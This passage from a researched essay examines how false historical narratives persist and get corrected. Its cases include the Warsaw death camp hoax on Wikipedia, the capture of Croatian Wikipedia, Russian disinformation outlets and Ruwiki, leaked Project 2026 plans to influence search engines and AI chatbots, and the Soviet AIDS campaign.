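The records also should not be combined with Kumar's percentages, which cover only articles that had been through patrol. The first three articles in the table appeared in 2005 and 2006, before patrols began. Patrols have not prevented every such long run. In August 2020, no article created after they began could have been more than 12 years and 9 months old, but Isaacson's biography, which appeared seven months after they started, has since outlasted all three.

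### The Warsaw gas chamber

The German occupiers ran a concentration camp in the ruins of the Warsaw ghetto from July 1943 to August 1944. They made the prisoners, mostly Jews from other countries, clear the rubble. About 4,000 to 5,000 prisoners died, and historians estimate that around 20,000 people were killed at the site, including Poles brought there for execution. From August 2004, English Wikipedia instead described a death camp where 200,000 people had died, with a gas chamber in a tunnel near Warsaw West station. A later version put the dead at "well above 212,000", as quoted in JNS's *Wikipedia’s ‘longest-running hoax’ about fake Warsaw death camp revealed*. Most of the supposed victims were non-Jewish Poles.

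The story came from Maria Trzcińska, a Polish judge who had served on the communist government's commission on Nazi crimes. Benjakob reports in *The Fake Nazi Death Camp*, an investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, that neither the commission nor its successor, the Institute of National Remembrance, ever published her work. Trzcińska published it independently, and two historians appointed by the institute then refuted it. The claim was therefore one person's unsupported theory, which others found useful. That makes it closer to Hans Voigt's estimate for Dresden than to a state plant like the Soviet account of Katyn.

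The first of the two historians, Bogusław Kopka, published a book on the camp in 2007. In 2010 Zygmunt Walkowski, a specialist in wartime photographs, showed that the ventilation shafts supposedly used for the gas were built decades after the war. The Wikipedia editors Smallbones, Indy beetle and 3family6 (2019) report in The Signpost that another editor, K.e.coffman, removed some of the false material on 5 and 6 May 2019, and that Icewhiz, also an editor, dealt with the rest on 27 and 28 August. By then the claim had been online for 15 years. The correction lag was 12 years counted from Kopka's book, or nine counted from Walkowski's findings.

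None of the usual warning signs applied. The article's author, Krzysztof Machocki, was a well-known editor and a spokesperson for the Polish branch of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia. The camp was real, so a quick search would have confirmed that it existed. The first version also said that the Germans had burnt the files and blown up the tunnel, which gave readers a reason not to expect evidence. Editors disputed the death-camp claim over the years, as Smallbones and colleagues note, but did not manage to remove it.

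The footnotes made the false entry harder to remove. Many pointed to Polish texts that most editors of English Wikipedia could not read. One cited an authoritative-sounding press release from the Institute of National Remembrance, but the release was quoting a group that supported Trzcińska's theory and wanted a monument to the camp's victims. Editors also cited the institute as confirming finds of Zyklon B, the poison used at Auschwitz, though its historians had found no such evidence. They calculated the total death toll by multiplying one witness's daily figure by the number of days the camp had operated.

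By the time of the rewrite, editors had translated the article into a dozen languages, and the English version had drawn more than half a million views. The claim had also spread to other English articles, including the one on extermination camps, which listed Warsaw alongside Auschwitz and Majdanek. Benjakob also alleges a systematic effort by Polish nationalists to rewrite articles on the war, which is a separate matter from who invented the claim. There is no evidence that Machocki, who had died by the time the story broke, knew the claim was false.

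Smallbones and colleagues attribute the word "hoax" to Icewhiz and Haaretz rather than adopting it themselves. That choice affects the records of the longest hoaxes. A year after the Warsaw article was rewritten, The Signpost named Mustelodon the longest hoax yet documented, at 14 years 9 months. Evidently, a false account inside a genuine article can last longer than that and still not be counted.

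### Circular sourcing

Wikipedia's article on Nazi concentration camps gave the inflated death toll for the Warsaw camp and cited Wikipedia's own article on that camp as its source. A reader who followed the citation could at least see that it led back to Wikipedia. Circular sourcing is harder to spot because an outside publication copies the error and editors then cite that publication as independent support.

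In February 2009 an anonymous user added a false forename, Wilhelm, to the long list of real ones in German Wikipedia's article on Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, who was about to become economics minister. Within a few days, several news outlets, including Spiegel Online, had copied the name, and someone had cited Spiegel Online as proof when other Wikipedia editors doubted it.

Books can keep an error in circulation for much longer. The Irish news site The Journal reported that the invented god Jar'Edo Wens appeared in Matthew McCormick's book *Atheism and the Case Against Christ*, in a chapter on gods that people no longer worship. Anyone who checked the Wikipedia article against the book would have found that they agreed. After editors deleted the English article in March 2015, the god remained for a time in several other language editions, including Polish.

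The best defence is to compare dates. Wikipedia's edit history shows the day a claim first appeared there. If every outside source for the claim was published later, an editor should not count any of them as independent without finding out where its author got the information. This check would have exposed the Wilhelm claim at once. It would not have helped with the Warsaw camp, because Trzcińska's theory was older than the Wikipedia article.

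## Organised editing and substitute encyclopedias

The Wikipedia editors who doubted that the Warsaw death camp existed tried unsuccessfully for years to get the claim removed. A determined group can deliberately make a narrative just as hard to remove, without inventing anything a fact-checker could catch, by choosing the sources and then wearing down or blocking anyone who objects. A state can also publish material for Wikipedia's editors to cite, or build its own encyclopedia.

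### How a group keeps hold of an article

Wikipedia's editors settle disagreements by discussion, first on a page attached to the article and then on noticeboards. Few volunteers have time to argue the same point every month, so people who answer every objection and come back after every defeat can win because the others give up.

The choice of sources matters as much. Suppose historians estimate that 50,000 people died in a camp, and a denier puts the figure at 2,000. An article that presents these as competing estimates misleads readers about what historians think, even if each footnote is accurate. No filter would flag it, and a patroller looking for hoaxes would find that the camp and the books exist.

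Some volunteers also hold posts with powers over other users, and *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) explains how these posts can be misused. Administrators can block users, and bureaucrats appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch one person posing as several. Each of Wikipedia's 300 or so language editions largely chooses its own leaders and enforces its own rules, so a group that fills all these posts can block its critics and answers to almost nobody.

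### Croatian Wikipedia

Such a group controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020. Kharazian and colleagues reconstructed the takeover from interviews with 15 people, most of them editors of the Croatian or Serbian editions. The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second set of administrators replaced them. One of the new administrators was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. Another coordinated allies in private chats on Discord and Telegram and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated account data as proof of innocence. The group also ran fake accounts to make its policies seem popular, according to a University of Washington summary quoted in The Signpost.

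The article on Jasenovac shows how the group used this power. Jasenovac was a camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian edition also gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as historians' work.

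Croatian users had been pointing out such distortions since at least 2013, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, began to act only in 2020, according to Undark's *Wikipedia has a language problem* (2021). The regional news site Balkan Insight had reported on the Jasenovac article in 2018. Kharazian and colleagues credit the eventual clean-up mostly to volunteers, who had removed many of the administrators by 2020.

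The Foundation published an assessment in June 2021, calling the affair "project capture". It also banned one of the administrators. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Foundation's description of the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Editors had filed several public requests for comment about Croatian Wikipedia, a procedure that lets volunteers bring a problem in one edition before the whole movement. The Signpost reported that the assessment treated the failure of this procedure as a weakness of Wikipedia's self-government in general.

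Serbian Wikipedia faced similar pressures and kept its independence. One of its founders recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who edited for a month and bureaucrat rights to anyone who stayed for two. An editor there put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about 50-50, so neither side could take over. The site wasn't neutral, and an early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings, but editors could still fight over such articles.

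Size is the obvious alternative explanation. Since 2016 the Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month and the Serbian one 318. Much of that gap comes from the number of speakers, since there are about 37 active editors per million Croatian speakers and 44 per million Serbian speakers. The Bosnian edition had only 44 active editors in all, but nobody captured it. Kharazian and colleagues argue that its small audience made it a less tempting target. That may be right, but with so few editions to compare, it is easy to find an explanation that fits all of them. The interviews also took place in 2022, after the outcomes were known, and the Serbian editors were explaining their own success.

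### The Holocaust in Poland on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia had more than 120,000 editors in August 2021, by Undark's count. A steward (a volunteer with powers across many editions) told Kharazian and colleagues that cliques pose little risk to such a mature project because its power structures are hard to subvert. The steward may be right about the edition as a whole, but a group can control the coverage of one subject without controlling the entire encyclopedia.

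In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a group of committed editors of spending ten years promoting a version of the Holocaust in Poland favoured by right-wing Polish nationalists. By their account, the articles minimised Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and insinuated that most Jews had supported communism. These are largely matters of emphasis. Some Poles did save Jews, but an article can still mislead by how often it mentions them.

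The two historians spent two years on the study. In Chapman University's *Exposing the Holocaust lies on the dark side of Wikipedia* (2023), Klein explains that they examined two dozen articles and more than 300 of the pages where editors argue about content. They found dozens of examples of distortion. This is strong evidence about those articles, but a study of two dozen cannot show how common distortion is across the subject.

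Several of the editors criticised in the study published replies. prchiz.pl's *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) lists replies by Piotr Konieczny in the history section of the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza, by an editor known as Volunteer Marek on Substack, and by Richard Tylman. The charge of intent is the hardest part of the study to prove. Edit histories record what people changed and discussion pages record the reasons they gave, but people who sincerely believe a nationalist version of history would leave much the same record as people who know it is false.

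English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, took up the dispute soon after the study appeared. Its ruling in May 2023 banned several editors from the subject. The committee rules on editors' conduct, not on what articles should say, so it did not settle whether the historians were right about the content. Other editors still had to check and rewrite the articles.

| | Croatian Wikipedia | The Holocaust in Poland |
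|---|---|---|
| Period | At least 2011 to 2020 | About ten years up to 2023 |
| Extent of control | The whole edition | One subject, as alleged |
| Main evidence | Foundation assessment; 15 interviews | Two dozen articles; over 300 discussion pages |
| Remedy | Volunteers removed administrators; the Foundation banned one | The committee banned several editors from the subject |
| Outcome | New administrators, still repairing the damage | Content left to other editors |
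| State involvement shown | No | No |

Nobody has shown that a government was behind either case. Chapman University's *Research Reveals Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) describes the editors as having "no ties to any government". The Foundation's phrase "political allies" suggests party sympathies, which is far from evidence of state direction. So on current evidence, neither distortion is a planted narrative. They still show what a state could do with a few patient volunteers, and outsiders would struggle to detect its involvement because an edit history does not show who is paying an editor.

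### Links to Russian outlets

A state can also supply the sources and leave the editing to others. EUvsDisinfo's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* (2022) looked for links to four websites: SouthFront, NewsFront, InfoRos and the Strategic Culture Foundation. All four have ties to Russian intelligence, and the US Treasury has sanctioned them. The researchers found articles with these links through Wikipedia's search, search engines and commercial link databases, then checked each article's past versions to see when editors had added or removed the references.

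At least 625 Wikipedia articles cited one of the four outlets in late 2021, and at least 690 had done so at some point. Most of the articles were about conflicts in the Middle East. Russian Wikipedia had the most, with 136 articles, followed by the Arabic edition with 70.

The total of 690 is probably too low. English Wikipedia's editors banned SouthFront and NewsFront in December 2019, after a single editor proposed it, and then removed most links to them. Removing that many links should have left a gap of more than 65 articles between the two totals. But search engines seldom list links that have been removed, so the researchers may have missed many of the articles that editors had cleaned up.

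They found no sign of a campaign, and neither the timing of the additions nor the main contributors' other activity looked suspicious. The most-viewed article that still had such a link was English Wikipedia's page on Iran, which cited the Strategic Culture Foundation's copy of a press release from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The press release was a valid source for the fact it supported. The danger is that such a link makes the outlet look respectable, so editors are less wary when it publishes something false.

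The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, consists of several hundred websites that repost material from Russian media and Telegram channels. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 language editions. The Finnish company CheckFirst had collected the links through Wikipedia's API, which lets programs query the site directly.

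| Language edition | Links to the Pravda network |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

The two counts cannot be combined to show a trend, because they cover different websites and are based on different methods. Wikipedia already had more than 55 million articles in 2021, so the Pravda links appeared in fewer than one article in 30,000. The links were concentrated in articles about the war in Ukraine and the people fighting it.

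The link figures do not establish that the network is succeeding in polluting Wikipedia, although CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* presents the links as evidence of this and DFRLab describes them as strategic. Nearly a third of the links were in Ukrainian Wikipedia, whose articles called the war an invasion and detailed Russian attacks and losses. Editors there had no obvious reason to help Moscow. The most-cited domain was the network's original site, which covers Crimea, and a volunteer looking for local news could easily have cited it without knowing who ran it. The link count also does not measure how many of the cited claims were false.

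Neither group appears to have published a recount, so it is unknown how many of the 1,907 links remain or how many links to the four older outlets there are now. The Pravda count does show that links were still in place 13 months after Viginum exposed the network, though editors may have added some of them during that time.

### Wikimedia Commons

In the summer of 2026 the Polish press reported a related problem on Wikimedia Commons, the free media library that supplies Wikipedia's illustrations. Spider's Web's *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026) relies on Marcin Żabiński, who heads a Polish research institute and sits on a panel that advises the foreign minister on disinformation. According to Żabiński, a significant share of the search results about Crimea lead to Russian state sources or media that share their outlook. Some of the files show rallies for joining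 Russia and the official signing of documents.

Żabiński's claim is plausible but imprecise, since "a significant part" is not a count. The photographs may well be authentic and accurately captioned, but the collection is distorted because one side of the conflict has released far more material under free licences than the other. An article illustrated from such a collection would show cheering crowds and leave out the repression that followed. Geekweek Interia goes further in its headline, *Rosjanie wzięli się za AI. Zalali propagandą słynny portal, by manipulować ChatemGPT*, claiming that Russians flooded the site to manipulate ChatGPT. Search results cannot prove that motive, and a government press office has ordinary reasons to give its photographs away.

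Adding Ukrainian photographs and clearly labelling the state sources would help more than deleting the Russian files, which would not fix the imbalance. Some of those files are also useful historical records.

### Ruwiki

Russia has also built encyclopedias that it can control from the start. DFRLab previously reported on one, Runiversalis, which imitates Wikipedia and promotes the Kremlin's views. Ruwiki, which began in 2023, is a much larger effort. Its director, Vladimir Medeyko, formerly headed Wikimedia's Russian chapter, which closed under political pressure in late 2023.

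Wikipedia publishes its text under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. Ruwiki's creators copied all 1.9 million articles of Russian Wikipedia, according to *Ruwiki (Wikipedia fork)*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on its rival. The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia* calls the result mostly a straightforward copy. The changes are in articles on sensitive topics. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Party line editing* (2024) reports that Ruwiki's staff regularly remove criticism of the government, reports of torture in prisons, and mentions of people the state has labelled "foreign agents". Ruwiki's article on the 2022 massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha calls the killings a "provocation".

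Ruwiki is therefore harder to recognise as propaganda than the Great Soviet Encyclopedia was. Someone who looks up a chemical element or a French river gets Wikipedia's text, and so has little reason to distrust the article on Bucha. But because Ruwiki is a copy, outsiders can compare it with the original, whereas a historian of the Soviet encyclopedia could compare versions only if a subscriber had kept the Beria pages. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues made this comparison in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* to study how Ruwiki had altered the text to comply with Russian law.

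Since January 2026, Ruwiki has let only verified editors make changes. It uses AI to write new articles and update old ones, and its creators promote a built-in neural network as an advantage over competitors. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) found that the network had trouble with politically awkward questions.

Observers disagree about whether Ruwiki has succeeded. Bloomberg's reporters write that Russia has succeeded in building a rival to Wikipedia, while Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026) says that years of government-funded attempts to replace Wikipedia "have largely fallen flat". They are probably judging different things. Ruwiki exists, works and has spread to other languages spoken in Russia, but there is no sign that readers have left Wikipedia for it by choice. Choice may matter less in future, because in December 2025 Ruwiki became available through Sferum, an educational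 platform, where it can reach pupils who weren't looking for it.

### Project 2026

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for the Russian government, planned reference sites that would hide their origin, unlike Ruwiki, which is openly Russian. Writing for Bloomberg in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) describe 73 leaked files dated from May 2023 to April 2026, including proposals, screenshots and internal chats. The files outline Project 2026, a network of Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks intended to influence search engines and AI chatbots as well as readers.

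The files are probably genuine. Most lack the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers recognised the content and style from earlier leaks. Bloomberg also checked historical internet records for 42 websites that appear in the screenshots. All 42 had existed, almost all at the same Russian address that appears in the files, which would have been hard for a forger to arrange.

The evidence of state direction is also good. In the chats, a Kremlin official named Sofia Zakharova discusses funding and approvals. In July 2024 she wrote that the team was waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff.

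One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, called for an Armenian site cloned from Wikipedia. The agency's editors would identify the most-read pages and insert their own material, including invented crimes by a leading politician. The agency hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months, although Armenia's election was less than eight weeks away. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their hosting company had recently suspended. The sites were registered in January, so they cannot have originated with the April proposal unless it revised an earlier plan.

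According to a planning document for Germany dated 15 January, 200,000 pages had already been created. The targets were to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and to "train" six AI platforms a month. Outsiders cannot train a commercial model directly, so "train" presumably means making the edited articles available to these systems in the hope that they use them. The document does not name the sites, so the planners' claim is the only evidence for the page count.

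| Project | What the planners wanted | What exists or existed | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruwiki | A replacement for Wikipedia that obeys Russian law | A copy of 1.9 million articles, with sensitive ones rewritten | Available on a school platform; no sign that it has displaced Wikipedia |
| Armenian reference site | 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three Wikipedia-style sites, since suspended | None documented |
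| German reference site | 100 edited articles and six "trained" AI platforms a month | 200,000 pages, according to the planners | None documented |

Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won the June election decisively despite the false stories Russia had spread about him. The result gives no reason to think the sites had much influence, though it does not prove they had none. The agency's staff were also asking the Kremlin for money and approval, so they had a motive to exaggerate their work, much as Stasi officers had with the AIDS campaign.

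### Russia's case against Wikipedia

Russian officials accuse Wikipedia of doing what the Social Design Agency planned to do. On 19 November 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it could be declared "undesirable". The prosecutors alleged a "targeted information campaign" to destabilise Russia but gave no evidence, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) noted.

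Two days later a member of the Duma, Anton Nemkin, defended the warning in RT's *Депутат Немкин* (2026). Nemkin said that Wikipedia had long ceased to be neutral, but named no article. The main complaint was that the Foundation ignores Russian law and decides for itself which of the state's demands to meet. This is true, and Russian courts have repeatedly fined the Foundation for refusing to delete articles on the war in Ukraine. But an article can break Russian law and still be accurate, so the fines don't show whether Wikipedia falsifies history.

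Vetokhin (2026) makes more specific charges in *Фабрика фейков* ("Fake factory"), an article for the Russian news agency FedPress, including that foreign-language editions contain entire invented eras of Russian history. This probably refers to a real hoax, described in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, in which a woman posing as a scholar filled Chinese Wikipedia with imaginary medieval Russian states and battles. One article described a silver mine that supposedly employed more than 40,000 people. A Chinese novelist exposed the hoax while researching a book. It supports the charge that Wikipedia can contain false Russian history for years, but it was one private person's work, and nothing connects it to a campaign by the Foundation or a Western government.

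The charge about AI is also partly true and partly exaggerated. In June 2026 Senator Alexei Pushkov complained about an answer from Google's AI on who was to blame for the Second World War. The AI had named Hitler's Germany as chiefly responsible but added that Soviet policy had created conditions for the war. Ananyeva (2026), in *Сенатор Пушков назвал новые инструменты, искажающие историю*, reports Pushkov's explanation that AI repeats whatever view dominates the English-language web and barely distinguishes a serious author from a blogger.

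Pushkov has a point about the mechanism, since developers' quality filters generally do not check facts, but the example is weaker. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact in August 1939, and the Red Army invaded eastern Poland the next month. Historians disagree about how much weight to give Soviet policy, but mentioning it after blaming Germany is not falsification. A single answer also cannot show how AI systems generally treat the subject, and this one does not show that Wikipedia was the source.

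FedPress reports that experts want "sovereign" sources of knowledge as the remedy. Ruwiki is the existing model, and Medeyko has explained its editing by saying that "Russia has its own laws". Ruwiki is the source that misleads readers about Bucha.

As of early December 2026 the prosecutors had issued only a warning. If they act on it, the authorities could block Wikipedia, and its editors in Russia could face fines and then criminal charges, according to Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026). Those editors are among the people best placed to correct Russian Wikipedia, which held nearly half of the Pravda links that CheckFirst found.

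## How long the cases lasted and which corrections worked

The main cases have very different histories. The table gives five dates for each, as far as historians have established them. The forged order is the document that put Dresden's dead at 202,040. It was probably the work of a German ministry, but this is not certain. The figure of 135,000 and the Warsaw death camp story came from private individuals, so they are included for comparison.

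| Case | Planted | Entered | Exposed | Corrected | Last repeated | Years to exposure | Correction lag (years) | Residue (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katyn | 1943 | 1953 | 1952 | 1990 | 2023 | 9 | 37 | 33 |
| Dresden, forged order | 1945 | 1966 | 1966 | None | 1995 | 21 | Open | 29 |
| Dresden, 135,000 dead | 1963 | 1963 | 1966 | None | 2023 | 3 | Open | 57 |
| Germ warfare in Korea | 1952 | 1998 | 1998 or 2013 | None known | 1998 | 46 or 61 | Open | Unknown |
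| AIDS from Fort Detrick | 1983 or 1985 | None known | 1992 | Does not apply | 2018 | 7 or 9 | Does not apply | 26 |
| Warsaw death camp | Before 2004 | 2004 | 2007 or 2010 | 2019 | Unknown | At least 3 | 9 or 12 | Unknown |

The correction lag starts at exposure or entry, whichever came later. The residue runs from the correction, or from exposure if no correction date exists, to the last known repetition.

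Katyn's 37-year lag depends on what counts as a correction. Soviet encyclopedias had dropped the subject by the third edition (1969–1978), so counting that omission as a correction would shorten the lag to 16 to 25 years. The Dresden books have no end date because a library copy from 1966 still contains the forged order, regardless of what the publisher printed later. How much of the Korea narrative remains is unknown, probably because nobody has searched thoroughly for later repetitions.

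The four stories planted by states took between 7 and 61 years to expose. In three cases, the decisive evidence came from the side that had spread the story: German police reports for Dresden, Soviet documents and a Chinese officer's memoir for Korea, and a Russian intelligence chief's admission for AIDS. Katyn took only nine years, probably because the bodies had already been found and witnesses could testify abroad.

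### Estimates for each channel

Only two of the six cases have both an entry date and a correction date, so an average duration across all six would be meaningless. It is more useful to examine each channel separately and draw on the related studies of hoaxes, retracted papers and polls.

| Channel | How long falsehoods last | Evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open encyclopedias | Two days to 4 years for an ordinary false statement or bad citation; 9–12 years for a defended account | 36 test sentences and a study of retracted papers; one defended account | Too long for defended accounts in general |
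| State-controlled works | 16–37 years | One case, Katyn | Too short for states that still control their archives |
| Scholarly citations | Repetition for at least 11–29 years after exposure | Two Dresden figures and one retracted clinical trial | Lower bounds, but from unusually notorious cases |
| Public belief | Half-life of 75 years or more, possibly no decline | One belief, measured in two American polls | Probably too long |

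The estimate for open encyclopedias includes no proven case of a state planting a narrative. It assumes that a planted sentence lasts about as long as a test sentence or a citation to a retracted paper, which is reasonable if nobody defends the planted sentence. The upper figure comes from the Warsaw article, which became famous because it had lasted so long.

Historians can date the Katyn cover-up because the Soviet Union fell and some of its files became public. States that survive keep their files closed, and their false entries may stay in print where researchers can't count them. The sample therefore favours cover-ups that ended, which may make planted narratives seem shorter-lived than they are. It also favours famous cases, which could have the opposite effect, because a lie about a minor incident might have disappeared with the next edition.

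Repetitions of a false claim in scholarship are recorded only if someone notices them, and Irving's trial gave historians a reason to look for those about Dresden. An obscure false figure could have lasted just as long unnoticed, or authors could have stopped citing it within a few years. Pollsters asked about AIDS in 1995 because the theory was well known by then. They would not have asked about a planted story that people had already forgotten, so there would be no first poll to compare with a later one.

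### What each correction changed

| Correction | What changed | What did not | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission by the perpetrator (Katyn 1990, AIDS 1992) | Moscow stopped blaming Germany; Russian outlets mostly moved on to other diseases | Only 24% of Russians knew of the Katyn admission in 2010; American belief about AIDS barely moved | Collapse of Soviet rule |
| Release of archives (Katyn 1992, Korea 1998) | Proof that the Politburo ordered the Katyn killings; new evidence against the germ-warfare charge | Opponents called the papers forged or unverifiable | The same collapse |
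| Expert commission (Dresden, 2010) | A documented maximum of 25,000 dead | Russia's foreign ministry used 135,000 in 2023 | Police reports had pointed to 25,000 since 1966 |
| Court judgment (Irving, 2000) | Irving's private letters became public | Old editions remain in libraries; Irving still defends 135,000 | The authentic order had been public since 1977 |
| Government rebuttal (AIDS, 1987) | A Soviet newspaper denied the story | Some outlets went on spreading it | AIDS in the Soviet Union; Gorbachev's diplomacy |
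| Retraction notices | 5.4% of later citing passages acknowledged the retraction | 107 of 112 articles citing one trial did not mention it | Some authors may have learned of the problem elsewhere |
| Deletion or source ban (Wikipedia) | False text and most links to two Russian outlets disappeared | Copies survived in books and other language editions | Few, since editors did the removing |

Deletion has the clearest effect because the editors who decide on it also carry it out. But each deletion affects only one site, and an operator with several hundred domains can open another.

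The effects of admissions and archives are much harder to isolate, because the upheaval that led to the Katyn admission, the release of the execution order and Primakov's statement on AIDS also allowed Russian newspapers to report them. A secure Soviet government would probably have made none of these disclosures, so nobody can say what an admission achieves by itself.

New documents also persuade some readers far more than others. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) says Soviet copies of wartime communications decisively debunked the germ-warfare charge, but the copies did not persuade Endicott and Hagerman. Russia could settle much of this argument by letting historians examine the originals, though releasing the Katyn order did not silence deniers.

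The Dresden commission and the Irving judgment barely changed the best estimate of the death toll, but they gave readers better reasons to trust it. Retraction notices are the best organised of these corrections, yet most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction.

### The Active Measures Working Group

The US government's campaign against Soviet disinformation is the fullest test of official rebuttal. In 1981 the Reagan administration set up the Active Measures Working Group under the State Department, with members from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the US Information Agency, which handled America's public relations abroad. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) reconstructs the group's history from government records and interviews with members. The group had fewer than 20 members, all part-time, and no budget of its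 own.

According to *What's Old Is New Again*, members collected suspect stories, traced their origins, and published the evidence, a method they summed up as "report, analyze, publish". The CIA's foreign media monitoring service had seen the *Patriot* letter on AIDS appear in India and then watched the Soviet press repeat it. Dennis Kux, the first chairman, wanted factual presentations without ideological argument. Kathleen Bailey, who took over in 1986, recalled that members often knew a story was Soviet but kept quiet because they could not prove it.

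This restraint made the group more believable, but it also makes its record look better than it was, because a count of its successes leaves out the forgeries it let pass. Schoen and Lamb acknowledge that the group concentrated on cases it was likely to win.

The group sent short bulletins to embassies, briefed officials and reporters in Africa, Asia and Europe, and held conferences for journalists. Some editors became more careful. When an Austrian publication received a forged document, it checked with the US embassy in Vienna, and the Austrian press then reported the forgery as Soviet disinformation. Printing and mailing 5,000 copies of the group's 1987 report cost $12,000. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent $3–4 billion a year on active measures, though that covered far more than false stories.

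That report, the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities*, came out in August 1987 and set out the factual and scientific errors in the Soviet story. Its cover showed a *Pravda* cartoon of a scientist handing the Pentagon the AIDS virus. Congress had required an annual report at the urging of Newt Gingrich, a Republican congressman, and State Department officials worried that the report would disrupt an upcoming summit.

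Washington also withheld joint AIDS research, which Moscow wanted. At a health meeting in April 1987, American officials told the Soviets there would be none while the campaign continued. *Soviet Active Measures*, a folder of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, contains the argument that followed. On 15 July Charles Wick, the head of the Information Agency, wrote that despite American protests the disinformation "has not decreased", and proposed suspending other scientific exchanges too. Shultz, the secretary of state, refused to suspend the other exchanges because they benefited the United States, but kept the ban on AIDS research. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, thought Soviet scientists' growing concern about the disease might give Washington some leverage.

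When Gorbachev met Shultz in October, he produced a heavily marked copy of the August report and complained that it was "nourishing hatred" of the Soviet Union. Shultz had not read it but refused to apologise. *Izvestiya* published the denial a week later.

### Whether the group made Moscow stop

The timing and Gorbachev's evident irritation both support the group's claim to success. Herbert Romerstein, one of its senior members, remembered the stories stopping "as if a faucet was turned off". In 1988 the Soviet news agency Novosti agreed to meet regularly with the Information Agency about false stories, and the two sides set up a fax link for complaints. In TIME's *Lessons From the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), the historian Douglas Selvage says years of exposure put effective pressure on Moscow.

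The campaign did not stop all at once, however. Gorbachev told Wick there would be "no more disinformation", but accounts differ on when. Schoen and Lamb put the remark a few days after the October meeting, while *What's Old Is New Again* puts it at the Washington summit in December. Hi-story Lessons also gives December, and adds that Gorbachev had just seen evidence that the AIDS story was still in use. If that account is right, the October denial had not ended the campaign.

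A more serious objection is that exposure failed for years before it appeared to work. American officials detected four Soviet forgeries in 1980 and twelve in 1983, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The Soviet-controlled press ran the AIDS story more than 40 times in 1987 alone, well after the group had begun to rebut it.

By the autumn of 1987 Moscow had other reasons to drop the AIDS charges. The disease was spreading at home. A US State Department analysis from that year noted that Soviet health officials rejected the charges and that the Politburo had approved more research with Western experts. Even so, the analysts expected the charges to continue. In *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS*, McSweegan could not tell whether the later reversal came from Gorbachev's policy of openness or from rival factions in the bureaucracy.

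Bailey left at the end of 1987, and the group's last bulletin appeared in January 1988. One official told Schoen and Lamb that Shultz, annoyed by the row with Gorbachev, had ordered the State Department to stop producing such reports. The US Information Agency's *Soviet Active Measures in the "Post-Cold War" Era* (1992) found that crude anti-American stories still decreased markedly between 1988 and 1991. They made a partial comeback from the autumn of 1990, when Communist hard-liners regained influence in Moscow. The overall decline is rough evidence that exposure had not been the main thing holding Moscow back, since disinformation should otherwise have recovered as the group faded.

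The volume of disinformation therefore seems to have followed Soviet politics more closely than it followed American rebuttals. This isn't conclusive, because the Information Agency continued the work and the new complaints system may have helped. The agency also had an interest in finding that the threat persisted, since it used its report to argue for continued monitoring.

Other people kept the AIDS story going. *Disinformation squared* describes Stasi officers trying to interest the Bulgarians in the story as late as 1989. A documentary featuring the Segals ran three times on West German television that year and on Britain's Channel Four in 1990. The Stasi claimed to have helped pay for the film, but its makers deny this.

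Schoen and Lamb argue that the group hastened Gorbachev's decision to change course, though they concede he might have done so without it. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim. They found no systematic surveys of foreign opinion from before and after the group's briefings. There is reasonable evidence that the group influenced the Soviet government, but none that it reduced the number of people who believed the AIDS story.

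### Why corrected claims keep their influence

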